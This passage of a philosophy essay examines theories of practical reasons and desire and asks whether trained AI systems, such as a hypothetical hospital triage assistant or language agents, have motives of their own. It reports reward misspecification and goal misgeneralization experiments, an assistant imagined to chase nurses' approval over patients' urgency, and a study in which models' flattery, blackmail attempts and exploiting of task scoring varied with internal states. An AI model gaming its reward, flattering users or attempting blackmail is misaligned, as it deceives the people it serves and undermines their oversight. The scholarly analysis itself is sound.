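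Williams starts from the agent's *subjective motivational set*, his term for everything in her that can move her to act. It includes her desires in the ordinary sense, as well as her loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to value some things over others. None of these has to be selfish. In the formulation Williams later preferred, an agent has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads from this set to her doing it. Deliberation includes finding means to ends, fitting several aims into a day, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and thinking about what would make for an entertaining evening when all she knows is that she wants to be entertained.

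Ines easily meets this condition. She wants her patients to recover, the result suggests that this one may not, and examining him is an obvious response. She may have this reason even before she reads the result, because Williams allows that people can be ignorant of their own reasons, as long as the unknown fact is fairly close at hand. Her reason to examine him may still be outweighed, since she also has a reason to go home and the condition does not determine which is stronger.

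Schroeder begins with two people invited to the same party. Ronnie likes dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. As Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, puts it, the Humean theory claims that *all* reasons are explained in the way that Ronnie's is. His own formula for this is:

- A fact R is a reason for an agent to do A if and only if the agent has a desire for some outcome *p*, and R is part of what explains why her doing A would promote *p*.

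An action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than it would be if the agent did nothing. Suppose that patients with a result like this one recover in 97 cases out of 100 if a nurse examines them promptly and in 90 if nobody does. Examining the patient then raises the probability of the recovery Ines wants from 0.90 to 0.97. If his haemoglobin had been steady, an examination would have made no difference. The fall in haemoglobin therefore helps explain why examining him promotes his recovery, and so it is a reason for Ines to examine him.

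If someone asks Ines why she is examining the patient, she will mention his haemoglobin, not her desires. This fits Schroeder's theory, which treats her desire as a *background condition* that makes the test result a reason for her but is not itself the reason. Schroeder also denies that there is a more basic reason to fulfil our desires, which would itself need explaining. On his view, a fact's being a reason just is its standing in this relation to a desire.

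Street starts from an agent's judgements about reasons instead of the agent's desires. In her 2008 definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a fact is a reason for an agent to do something when the judgement that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" the agent's other judgements about reasons. Philosophers call this view *constructivism* because the agent's standpoint determines which of these judgements are correct, and there is no further truth about reasons independent of that standpoint.

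Ines judges that the fall in haemoglobin is a reason to examine the patient. This judgement withstands scrutiny because she also judges that hidden bleeding is worth catching early and that tiredness does not excuse skipping a check. If she were tempted to count the patient's rudeness to her as a reason to leave him until morning, that judgement would conflict with her conviction that rude patients deserve the same care as polite ones. His rudeness is therefore no reason to leave him, unless she is prepared to abandon that conviction.

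The three versions agree about Ines and about her colleague Otto, who doesn't care whether patients recover. If Otto wants to keep his job and would lose it for missing a bleed, he has a reason to examine the patient. If nobody would find out and nothing else he values is at stake, he has no reason to examine the patient, though he is still a bad nurse. The standards of nursing apply to him as the smoking-room rule applies to Foot's club member, and by themselves they give him no more reason to comply than that rule gives the club member.

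### The argument from explanation

The main argument for views of this kind begins with the thought that people sometimes act for reasons. Williams illustrates it with Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they would not take this back on learning that nothing he cares about could lead him to do it. They would then be claiming that he has what Williams calls an *external* reason, one that holds regardless of the agent's motivations. We can set out Williams's argument against such reasons as follows:

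1. If a fact is a reason for someone to act, he could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain his intentional actions.
3. So a reason must be able to motivate the person whose reason it is.
4. If it doesn't motivate him already, it must be able to do so through his deliberating correctly.
5. Deliberation can produce a new motivation only from motivations that he already has.
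6. So a person's reasons depend on his existing motivations.

Step 4 is needed because Owen might change his mind in the wrong way. His family's speeches could stir him into enlisting, but this would not show that he had been overlooking a reason. Someone who believes in external reasons needs Owen to change his mind because he is "considering the matter aright". Step 5 makes this difficult because, by hypothesis, Owen has no motivation from which deliberation would lead him to enlist.

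Each of the main premises is disputed. A familiar counterexample to the first involves a man who loves successful surprise parties and hates all other parties. His friends are waiting for him at home, which seems to be a reason for him to go home. But he could not act for that reason, because knowing about the party would spoil the surprise. Schroeder's formula implies that he does have a reason, since the waiting friends explain why going home would promote something he wants. A follower of Schroeder therefore cannot rely on the first premise and has to rely on the example of Ronnie and Bradley instead. But the fact that one reason depends on a liking for dancing doesn't show that every reason depends on something similar.

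The second premise is less secure than it looks, because philosophers disagree about what can motivate an agent. On Donald Davidson's influential model, a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, likewise holds that nobody acts without a desire. His opponents think a belief can be enough. Someone might walk back to a shop simply because she believes she was given too much change and ought to return it. Williams does not need to deny this, since he grants, for the sake of argument, that believing there is a reason to do something may itself be a motivation to do it. He asks how Owen could come to have such a belief by deliberating correctly.

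Other critics deny that reasons are states of mind. Esterhazy (2013) explains in *Reasons for Action* that philosophers such as Joseph Raz, Jonathan Dancy, T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit hold that reasons are usually facts about the world. When Jim puts on his raincoat as the first drops fall, his reason is that it is raining, not that he believes it is. Raz points out that people want to be guided by what is the case, and that a fact can be a reason for someone who hasn't noticed it. This is right, but it only counts against theories that identify reasons with desires and beliefs. A Humean can agree that the rain is Jim's reason and add that it is a reason for him because he wants to stay dry. The critics need a separate argument to show that some facts would be reasons for Jim whatever he wanted.

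The fifth premise matters most. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Williams's opponent here is Immanuel Kant, who thought that I can learn by reason alone that an action is right, and that once I know this I have a reason to do it. Kantians can accept that reasons are closely linked to what sound deliberation would lead someone to do, but they deny that sound deliberation always has to start from what the person happens to want. Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman look for the starting point in what it is to be an agent. Sinhababu, by contrast, claims that reasoning can change a person's desires only if one of its premises is a desire.

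Williams's account of deliberation makes this hard to settle. He gives imagination a large role and accepts that there are "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. Suppose that Owen spends a month helping soldiers to evacuate a flooded town and comes to admire them. He may have discovered a new way to pursue his old concern for people in danger, or he may have acquired a new concern. If deliberation includes the second kind of change, the fifth premise is false. If it doesn't, we need to know why, and the answer cannot simply be that deliberation starts from existing motivations. Esterhazy similarly finds that Williams's argument gives no independent grounds for its conclusion. The argument does show that anyone who believes in external reasons must explain how a person like Owen could reason his way to them, but it doesn't show that no such explanation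 is possible.

### How an agent can get its reasons wrong

Humean views make reasons depend on motivation, but they still allow for a standard of correctness, because agents can be mistaken about their reasons in several ways. In Williams's best-known example, a man who wants a gin and tonic picks up a bottle of petrol, believing that it contains gin. He thinks his desire for gin gives him a reason to mix the contents with tonic and drink them, but it doesn't, because his belief is false. We can still explain why he drinks, and his action is rational given what he believes.

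People also choose poor means. Ines may believe that a quick look from the doorway will reveal an internal bleed. On Schroeder's formula, she has no reason to look from the doorway if looking doesn't make the patient's recovery more likely. Failures of imagination can mislead people too. Someone may lose his longing to live on a remote island once he pictures a wet February there.

Another kind of mistake involves conflicting ends. Ines may want never to hand over an unfinished check and always to leave on time. She can't always do both, and Williams's broad notion of deliberation includes deciding which she cares about more. Such conflicts matter most in Street's theory, where a judgement about reasons is mistaken precisely when the agent's other judgements count against it. Ines could be wrong even about something she feels sure of, if it clashed with most of what she values.

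Reasons of this kind also don't come and go with an agent's moods. Ventham (2023), in *Morality without Categoricity*, defends a theory on which everything a person ought to do depends on her desires, including *standing* desires that she isn't feeling at the moment. Her example is Bren, who cares about a cause and ought to go to a protest for it. It is raining, the bus will be crowded, and a cat is asleep on Bren's lap, so she would much rather stay in. It would be convenient to stop caring about the cause, but she can't do this at will. Ventham suggests that this is much of what people mean when they call morality inescapable.

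All these mistakes are failures by standards that the agent's own motivations help to set. It is therefore easy to see why these standards have authority for the agent, which was hard to see with functional standards. A man who discovers that his gin is petrol already understands why the mistake matters. But the theory cannot criticise motivations that survive correction. Williams considers someone who needs medicine and has no interest in taking it. On his view, the person has no reason to take it if his lack of interest doesn't depend on a false belief and no amount of deliberation would change it. Williams stresses that we could seldom be sure of this, since we usually suspect that such a person does want to be well at some level. On Foot's theory, the medicine would still be good for him, because health is part of how human beings live.

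### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn thought that being moved to do something was not enough to give a person a reason to do it. He imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn held that such a state might explain why he turned on a particular radio, but that it "does not make the act sensible".

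In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss add that the man's behaviour is not a reflex. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes someone has attached explosives to them. When he reflects on what he is doing, he finds nothing to be said for it, since he doesn't enjoy it and it benefits nobody. Smithies and Weiss argue that a person has a reason only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has one. It would not be rational for this man to believe that, so he has no reason to turn on radios.

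This argument does not quite apply to Schroeder's view. Smithies and Weiss discuss *subjective* reasons, which concern what it is rational for someone to do given his limited information. Schroeder's formula is about *objective* reasons, which can exist even if the agent doesn't know about them. But Quinn's verdict seems just as plausible when the man is fully informed. If a neurologist fully explained his condition to him, he would understand why he kept turning on radios but still see no point in doing it.

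The example does not refute Williams either, at least on his later formulation, which claims only that a person without a suitable motivation has no reason, not that every motivation supplies one. Schroeder's formula is more vulnerable to the example because it gives a sufficient condition for a fact to be a reason. If the man's state is a desire for radios to be on, the formula implies that the fact that a switch controls the radio is a reason for him to press it.

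Humeans have replied in different ways. Michael Smith argues that the man has an urge to turn on radios, which stronger urges can override like any other. This is a good argument for calling the urge a desire, but Quinn asked whether such a desire gives the man any reason to act. When his theory seems to give people too many reasons, Schroeder generally answers that a reason may be real but have very little weight. He also denies that a reason's weight is simply proportional to the strength of the desire behind it, so a strong urge need not create a strong reason. But even a very weak reason can settle what to do when no other reason competes with it. If the man has a free afternoon and a room full of radios that are off, turning them on might be what he has most reason to do, and this is just as hard to believe as the claim that his urge gives him a reason at all.

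Smithies and Weiss offer a more attractive reply. They think that a desire gives us reasons only because it disposes us to feel attracted to what we desire, or averse to going without it. The radio man has no such feelings, so he has neither a reason nor, on their view, a desire. This explains the case well, but it changes the theory by making reasons depend on what an agent feels instead of what he is moved to do. Smithies and Weiss mention David Lewis's example of a madman who feels pain as we do but is not at all moved to prevent it. Since they hold that feelings provide reasons because of what it is like to have them, the madman would seem to have a reason to avoid his pain, even though nothing moves him to.

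Street can deal with the case without mentioning feelings. On her theory, an agent's reasons are constructed from the agent's own judgements about what counts as a reason. The radio man does not judge that a radio's silence is a reason to turn it on, so his disposition gives him no reason to do so. If a man sincerely judged that every silent radio was worth turning on, and all his other judgements supported this one, then on Street's view he would have a reason to turn them on.

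### A coherent Caligula

Radios are harmless, but the same reasoning applies to cruelty. Allan Gibbard introduced the example of an ideally coherent Caligula, an emperor who values making other people suffer. He has his facts right, chooses effective means, and has no other values that conflict with this one, so he makes none of the mistakes described so far. Street accepts that such a person could have conclusive reason to torture people. Many philosophers think this shows that something is wrong with her theory.

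In one of her replies, Street asks us to imagine people with strange values in more detail, such as Parfit's man who cares about his pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. He would happily choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Perhaps he starts to care about his Tuesday pain only when Tuesday begins, and it is too late. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's point that his earlier and later selves would then effectively be at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. With these details filled in, he no longer looks like an ordinary person with one odd preference.

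Caligula may also be more alien than he first appears. Actual tyrants have favourite children, wish to be admired and sometimes feel ashamed, and any of these could give them a reason to stop. When we insist that Caligula must have such a reason, we may be picturing someone with buried sympathies rather than the coherent Caligula of the example. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because even when we remember that he has no such sympathies, his victims' agony still seems to count against what he is doing.

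Humeans also point out that they can still criticize Caligula in many ways. Street distinguishes what he has moral reason to do from what he has reason to do overall. Williams says that we can call a person cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, or say that things would be much nicer if he were different. But Williams thinks we can't claim that he is being irrational, and that people who put their criticism in terms of reasons he does not have are relying on "bluff". Ventham compares morality to the law of a country, which is an objective standard but does not give everyone in the world a reason to follow it. She thinks moral obligations apply only to those with moral desires, so we can condemn Caligula in other ways but can't accuse him of breaching an obligation.

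It may help to separate understanding an agent's reasons from approving of them. *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025) connects Williams's view with his later interest in imaginatively taking up another person's outlook without endorsing it. A historian who wants to know why Caligula built a new prison has to work out what counted, for him, in favour of building it. When she says he had a reason to build it, she doesn't suggest that building it was in any way good, and his subjects may have excellent reasons to burn it down.

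Schroeder hopes to avoid the problem by showing that some reasons belong to everyone. People with different desires can share a reason if the same action promotes something each of them wants, and he suggests that another person's need for help may be a reason of this kind. Such a reason need not be weak, because he denies that a reason's weight depends on how strong the desire is or how well the action serves it. This account is hardest to extend to Caligula, because we would have to find something he wants that helping people would promote. He might want to keep a prisoner healthy so that he could torture her for longer, but that is not the kind of reason to help her that we were looking for.

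Street also argues that those who believe in reasons independent of anyone's values face a worse problem. There are countless coherent sets of values, including Caligula's and those of a man who cares only about counting blades of grass. If one of these sets is correct independently of what anyone thinks, it would be remarkable luck if it were ours. In believing that it is ours, we would be like people who are sure they have won a lottery without having seen the winning numbers. Her opponents can reply that we have no neutral way of assigning odds to sets of values, and that the badness of agony is better evidence than any such calculation. The lottery argument may give us a reason to doubt her opponents' theory, but it doesn't make her verdict on Caligula easier to accept.

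Foot would call Caligula's will defective. Humeans could agree, as long as the defect need not give him a reason to change. The example of the short-sighted man who likes his blurred hills gives their position some support, but he loses only a sharp view of the hills, whereas Caligula makes other people suffer.

### What an agent needs in order to have reasons

These theories are not specific to human beings. They require an agent to have something that sets its ends, such as desires, loyalties or judgements about what is worth doing. The agent must also be able to represent its situation, since otherwise it could not mistake petrol for gin or choose a useless means. Their other requirements differ. Schroeder requires a desire, in roughly the ordinary sense of a state that motivates, and a fact that explains how an action would promote the desire's object. Williams requires an agent that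 can deliberate and whose motivations can change as a result. Street requires an agent that can judge that one thing counts in favour of another, which many animals with desires probably cannot do. If Smithies and Weiss are right, an agent without feelings has no reasons based on desire, however effectively it pursues its goals.

None of these theories requires the agent to be alive or to belong to a natural kind, and they don't seem to restrict where its motivations come from. Williams excludes desires that depend on false beliefs, but he doesn't exclude a desire because it is regrettable or deviant, and he says nothing that would exclude one because someone else put it there. If the bioengineer had given the woman she created a love of navigating as well as a talent for it, the woman would have had a reason to read the map. She might lose that reason if she learned where the love came from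 and could no longer take it seriously, but this would depend on what else she cared about. An imposed end can therefore become an agent's own, provided the agent is moved by it. Which states of a trained AI system, if any, amount to being moved is a separate question.

The theories are easier to accept for humans because human motives are varied and widely shared. Otto doesn't care about his patients, but he may be proud of his record or dread facing the man's daughter in the corridor, and either would give him a reason to check for a bleed. Someone who wants to change his behaviour can usually appeal to a motive like these. An artificial agent might have none of them. If it were moved only by the nurses' approval, a quiet patient's falling haemoglobin would give it a reason to rank him higher only when doing so made the nurses more likely to approve.

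## What counts as motivation in a trained system

Four things might motivate the triage assistant, if anything does. One is the training reward, which went up when nurses were likely to approve of a ranking. Another is the goal its designers intended, which was to rank patients by medical urgency. A third is the goal it learned, if it learned one. Suppose it learned to put the patients who look most ill first, because the admission notes describe how patients look and nurses usually like rankings that follow those descriptions. The last is the goal in its instructions. Suppose that before each ranking, the hospital gives the assistant written instructions to follow a chart that awards points for pulse, temperature and breathing.

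The hospital's review found 100 errors by the standard of urgency and 40 by the standard of approval. Suppose it now checks the same 1,000 rankings against the notes and the chart:

| What we take the assistant to be after | Errors in 1,000 rankings |
|---|---|
| The reward: nurses' approval | 40 |
| The designers' goal: the most urgent first | 100 |
| The learned goal: the most ill-looking first | 10 |
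| The instructions: the highest chart score first | 130 |

On a motivational account, we have to know which row describes what moves the assistant before we can say how often it failed by its own standard. The designers' goal counts only if the assistant came to be moved by it. Ten errors is good evidence that the assistant is aiming at appearance, but the row with the fewest errors isn't always the right one, because agents can be bad at getting what they want. A darts player who keeps hitting the wall, for example, is probably still aiming at the board.

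### The coin and the end of the level

Designers sometimes fail to reward what they want. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes a case in which Popov and colleagues (2017) tried to teach a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, since a stacked brick is higher off the ground. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking.

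An agent's behavior can also diverge from what its designers intended when the reward is exactly right. Langosco and colleagues (2022) gave the classic demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. In each level, a character starts at the left and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent earned its reward by collecting it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent could still find its way through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

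Success rates alone can hide this. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels and tested it on levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent, used to measure how often an agent picks up the coin merely in passing, collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding lava and monsters. When it missed the coin, it kept going to the right.

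More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents ran past the coin less often when it was randomly placed in more of the training levels. In another replication, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to pursue coins anywhere in the level.

The experiment shows that an agent need not end up pursuing the reward it was trained on. It may instead pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. This doesn't show that the agent wanted to reach the end of the level, since it may have wanted nothing and only acquired a habit of moving right. To test for this, we could build a level in which the only route to the end goes left for a while, or put the end on the left. An agent that still got there would seem to have reaching the end as a goal, whereas one that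 kept pushing against the right-hand wall would not. If the agent has only the habit, then by Schroeder's formula it has no reasons at all, and running past the coin is a mistake only by the designers' standard.

### Four theories of desire

Whether a machine can want something depends partly on what wanting is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, survey several theories. On the least demanding, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Daniel Dennett similarly thinks that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. This might seem to give desires to thermometers, so he adds that treating the system as an agent must explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact.

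These theories favour the third row of the table, since "it wants the ill-looking first" predicts the assistant's rankings best. But we can predict the rankings just as well without mentioning a desire, by saying that the assistant sorts patients by words such as "pale" and "sweating". Attributing the desire is justified only if it helps us predict something else, such as what the assistant would do when the notes left those words out.

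According to Jerry Fodor, to desire something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right part in causing behaviour. The representation must have content and causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must largely hold of it. The chart in the assistant's instructions is a written representation with obvious content, and it may affect every ranking. If it does so in the right way, the assistant wants to follow the chart, and it failed to do so 130 times.

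Another theory ties desire to learning. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder (not the Mark Schroeder of the party example) holds that to want something is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward, which then shapes what one learns. The first row looks promising on this theory, but there are two difficulties. A separate program produced the score, so the assistant itself may never have represented approval. And if developers stop training before the hospital installs the assistant, nothing counts as a reward for it by the time it ranks its first real patient. The second difficulty also casts doubt on the theory itself, since a woman who lost the ability to learn from rewards would presumably still want her lunch. Butlin writes in the abstract of his chapter *Desire in AI*, on PhilPeople, that AI cases can help us evaluate proposed conditions for desire, and this seems to be one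 of them.

Finally, on the hedonic theory, an agent desires an outcome if it is disposed to feel pleasure when that outcome seems to obtain. If the assistant feels nothing, then it has no desires, and none of the four numbers measures its errors against a standard it has a reason to meet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act from duty without taking any pleasure in it. They add that if we met an advanced alien species, we could plausibly know that the aliens had desires while being unsure whether their minds had the right structure for consciousness.

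The alien example is a persuasive account of how we would recognise desires, but it doesn't show what gives anyone a reason. Smithies and Weiss, who think reasons of this kind come from feeling, could grant that the aliens have desires in some thinner sense and still ask whether those desires give the aliens reasons.

### Goals from reward learning

Patrick Butlin thinks that some trained systems have goals and others have only functions. A heart, for example, has a function but isn't an agent. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) begins with Fred Dretske's account of agency. On this account, a system acts when it has learned to produce a certain output in response to an inner state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good acts in this sense.

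Butlin points out that AlexNet, a breakthrough 2012 image classifier that sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, also passes this test. Its training resembled the first stage of a language model's training, except that it learned to predict the correct label instead of the next fragment of text. AlexNet developed internal patterns that correlated with pictures of pandas, and these patterns came to cause it to answer "panda". Yet it seems wrong to say that AlexNet was pursuing anything. Its answers had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

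Reinforcement learning is different because an action can be worth taking for what it makes possible later. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate, *Q(s, a)*, of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it adjusts this estimate in the direction of the following error:

*R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)*

Here *R* is the reward just received, *Q(s′, a′)* is the estimate for the best action in the new state, and *γ* is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

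Take the version of the triage assistant that can book scans. Each morning it can rank a patient straight away for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or it can reserve a scanner slot, which earns nothing. If it reserves the slot, it can then rank the patient with a scan for a reward of 4. Suppose all its estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and each adjustment goes half the way:

1. The first time it ranks with a scan, the error is 4, so its estimate for doing so rises from 0 to 2.
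2. The next time it reserves a slot, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0, or 1.8, so its estimate for reserving rises from 0 to 0.9.
3. After many mornings the estimates settle near 4 for ranking with a scan and 3.6 for reserving a slot, while the estimate for ranking straight away settles near 1.

The assistant now reserves the slot, although reserving has never earned anything in itself. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. On his view, an entity is an agent if and only if:

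- it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning;
- that process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

A language model that has only been pretrained fails this test, because its predictions in training did not affect which text came next. When people use the model, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but it has never learned to exploit this. An assistant that was rewarded for each ranking separately, and whose rankings did not affect which patients arrived next, would also be a doubtful case. Butlin denies that systems are generally agents if they only learn which of several options earns the most reward in an unchanging situation.

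Butlin holds that the goal of a system that passes the test is greater reward, since that is what training selected its actions for. This makes his account less motivational than it sounds, and he says explicitly that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. By his standard, the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is falling short of its own goal, whatever now drives its behavior. The standard comes from the agent's history, much as an etiological function does, except that it applies to the whole system.

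The strongest objection to the account concerns copies. Suppose engineers record everything the scanner assistant does and train a second system to give the same output in every situation, by showing it the right answers as AlexNet's trainers did. Butlin accepts that the copy is not an agent, because another system's learning explains its behaviour. That is reasonable for goals that come from history, but much harder to accept for motives. If two systems now represent the same things, weigh them in the same way and respond alike to new information, it would be odd for one to lack reasons because it learned by imitation.

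In later work, Butlin pays more attention to how a system chooses. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Such a system works out where each action would lead and chooses on that basis. This comes closer to Williams's deliberation, at least the part that finds means to ends.

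### The Valentine's Day party

Language agents seem more likely to have desires. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that stores memories, records goals and repeatedly prompts the model for the next action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focus on the residents of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory with an occupation, relationships and goals. The program records what the resident observes, prompts the model to rate each memory's importance, draws general conclusions from the memories, and plans the next day.

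One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She went all over town inviting people and asking what they would like to do at the party, and she used their answers in her plans. Without that goal, it would be very hard to explain why she had so many conversations or how the party took shape. She was disposed to bring the party about, the goal made sense of her behaviour, and an English sentence about the party helped cause what she did. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that she had beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories, and that the main exceptions are theories that require consciousness.

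Some readers will suspect that the resident is only a character in a story that the language model is writing. The teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reply, which compares the resident to a marionette. A marionette has no desires because each of its movements happens through the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about it. Nobody at Park's laboratory had any beliefs about which neighbour the resident should invite first, so this reason for denying that the marionette has desires doesn't apply to her. But the reply rules out only human puppeteers. It leaves open whether the model was reasoning about how to hold a party or continuing a text about someone who was, and whether there is a difference.

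In his reply, according to the same slides, Butlin grants that the residents are agents and that they represent their goals, but he denies that this is enough for desire. His example is the man who turns on radios, whose urge is unconnected to anything else he cares about. He therefore adds two conditions. The system must choose its actions through real practical reasoning, which succeeds or fails depending on whether the actions serve its objectives. It must also acquire and modify its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, as people do when frustration leads them to give up one of two conflicting aims. The residents of Smallville fail the second condition, because designers fixed their goals and the residents' reflections changed only their memories.

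For such cases, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can draw on Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and finding it genuinely attractive. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons its way to the action from its basic goals. This covers sending the invitations, which the resident did for the sake of the party, but not the party itself. It also counts the radio man as genuinely attracted to walking into a room, since he does so because he has worked out that there are radios inside. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* considers another possibility, that genuine desires require a connection with felt experience even if other desires do not. On this view the radio man would have no genuine desires, but neither would any machine without feelings.

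Butlin's second condition seems nearly right, but it is too strict because it requires a desire to have the right sort of past. If the bioengineer gave the woman she created a love of navigating, the woman did not acquire it through a process that made her desires cohere. She could still weigh it against her friendships, find that it spoiled her weekends, and come to care about it less. The condition should instead require that the desire can now respond to the rest of what she cares about. The party planner could presumably have cancelled the party if a friend had fallen ill, since the model can predict that people do this. But the sentence about wanting a party would have stayed in her description until a programmer deleted it.

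### Ends without feeling

In *Artificial Persons*, Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar (2026) argue that a system could have ends of its own without being sentient, that is, without any capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They use John Rawls's idea that a person, for political purposes, is someone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good, which includes the ends one wants to achieve for their own sake. They don't think current systems have these capacities, but they see no obstacle in principle to a system having them.

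Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask what each capacity is for. Rawls wants citizens to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. They argue that this requirement, though it looks like a demand about inner motives, responds to a worry about citizens who comply while it suits them and defect when the balance of power shifts. A commitment that holds across circumstances would address that worry, and a machine could have one whatever it felt. They treat ends similarly. An artist may devote her life to her work without caring whether it makes her happy, and nobody would say she lacks a conception of her good. A system that could describe its values, amend the description and reliably act on it would also have a conception of its good.

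A critic may object that nothing can go well or badly for such a system, any more than it is good for a spreadsheet to show a profit. Even if the system achieves its ends, they don't matter to it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that requiring a person's good to matter to that person was originally a way to oppose paternalism. It was meant to stop philosophers from telling people what is good for them regardless of what they care about. Using this requirement to overrule an agent's own account of its good reverses that purpose.

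This is a clever answer, but it assumes that an agent is already giving the account. If I tell a language model that it loves gardening, it will describe a good life full of roses, and if I then tell it that it loves stamps, it will leave out the roses. It isn't paternalistic to doubt such descriptions. Before we defer to what a system says about its ends, we need a reason to think that its statements express something that moves it. Robustness helps with cases like this one, but it isn't enough, because the radio man's urge may be as robust as anyone's love of art.

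One worry is that training has already given a system its values, so the system is not really the author of its conception of the good. This is not a problem for motivational theories, which allow an agent's ends to be its own even if others imposed them. People get many of their values from parents they did not choose. The more serious possibility is that training teaches a system to describe certain values fluently but gives it dispositions that don't match them, as a strict upbringing sometimes does to a child.

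Asking about motives separately from feelings also has a practical use. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) treats consciousness and robust agency as two routes by which an AI system might come to matter morally, and holds that there is a realistic possibility that each will lead to moral significance in the near future. Researchers could investigate whether a system plans, reasons and chooses in the relevant ways without first settling whether it feels anything.

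### Coherent preferences

If language models have motives, we might expect their choices to form a pattern. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models' preferences already reflect coherent value systems, but claims of this kind have met with a broad range of criticism.

One ordinary test of coherence is whether a chooser's preferences form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose we ask a model to choose between every pair of ten outcomes. There are 45 pairs and 120 sets of three outcomes. Random choices would form a circle in a quarter of those sets, or 30 on average. If the model's choices form a circle in only three, they are clearly not random.

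Coherent choices need not reflect anything a system wants. A program that always picks the outcome whose name comes first in the alphabet will never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A language model might be coherent because its training text came from people whose preferences were fairly coherent. We would learn more by repeating the same questions in a different wording, order or language, since an agent that cares about the outcomes should make the same choices however we describe them. The alphabetical program would fail this test if we translated the names, because their alphabetical order would change.

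Researchers have also looked at what models do. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models included a welfare assessment, which found that Claude "demonstrates consistent behavioral preferences" (summary quoted in Daily Nous 2025). Eleos AI, an organisation that Butlin and Robert Long run, carried out part of the assessment. Consistent behaviour is better evidence than consistent answers to a questionnaire, though it supports the dispositional theory of desire more directly than the others.

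Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they altered these representations directly, the model's preferences changed, as did how often it flattered users, attempted blackmail or exploited flaws in how a task was scored. So some of the model's choices depend on internal states that work across many contexts, and are not just responses to particular words. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) points out that these results do not show that the model feels anything or has a lasting character. Nobody has shown that the states organise attention, memory and readiness to act as an emotion does in a person.

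Developers now try to shape such dispositions deliberately. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Askell and colleagues published in 2026, describes the character, values and aims that the company wants the model to have. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe it as going far beyond rules about permitted and forbidden behaviour, in an attempt to give the model a general sense of who it is and what it ought to value. Claude's role is to help users and the operators who build services on it, but under the constitution it should also aim to benefit the world through that work. One of the people who shaped Claude's character said, in remarks that Daily Nous reproduced, that this character includes knowing when to be humorous, when to be caring, and how far to respect people's ability to form their own opinions.

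A document like this can appear in several rows of the table, because it states the designers' goal, and developers can use it to decide what to reward and put some of it in the model's instructions. None of this guarantees that the model learned the document's values, just as a company handbook that describes the staff as passionate about customer service doesn't make them so. If training succeeded, though, those values would be among the model's motives. On a motivational account, they would then be a standard for judging the model, for the same reason that Ines's concern for her patients is a standard for judging her.

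### A motive or a prompted pattern

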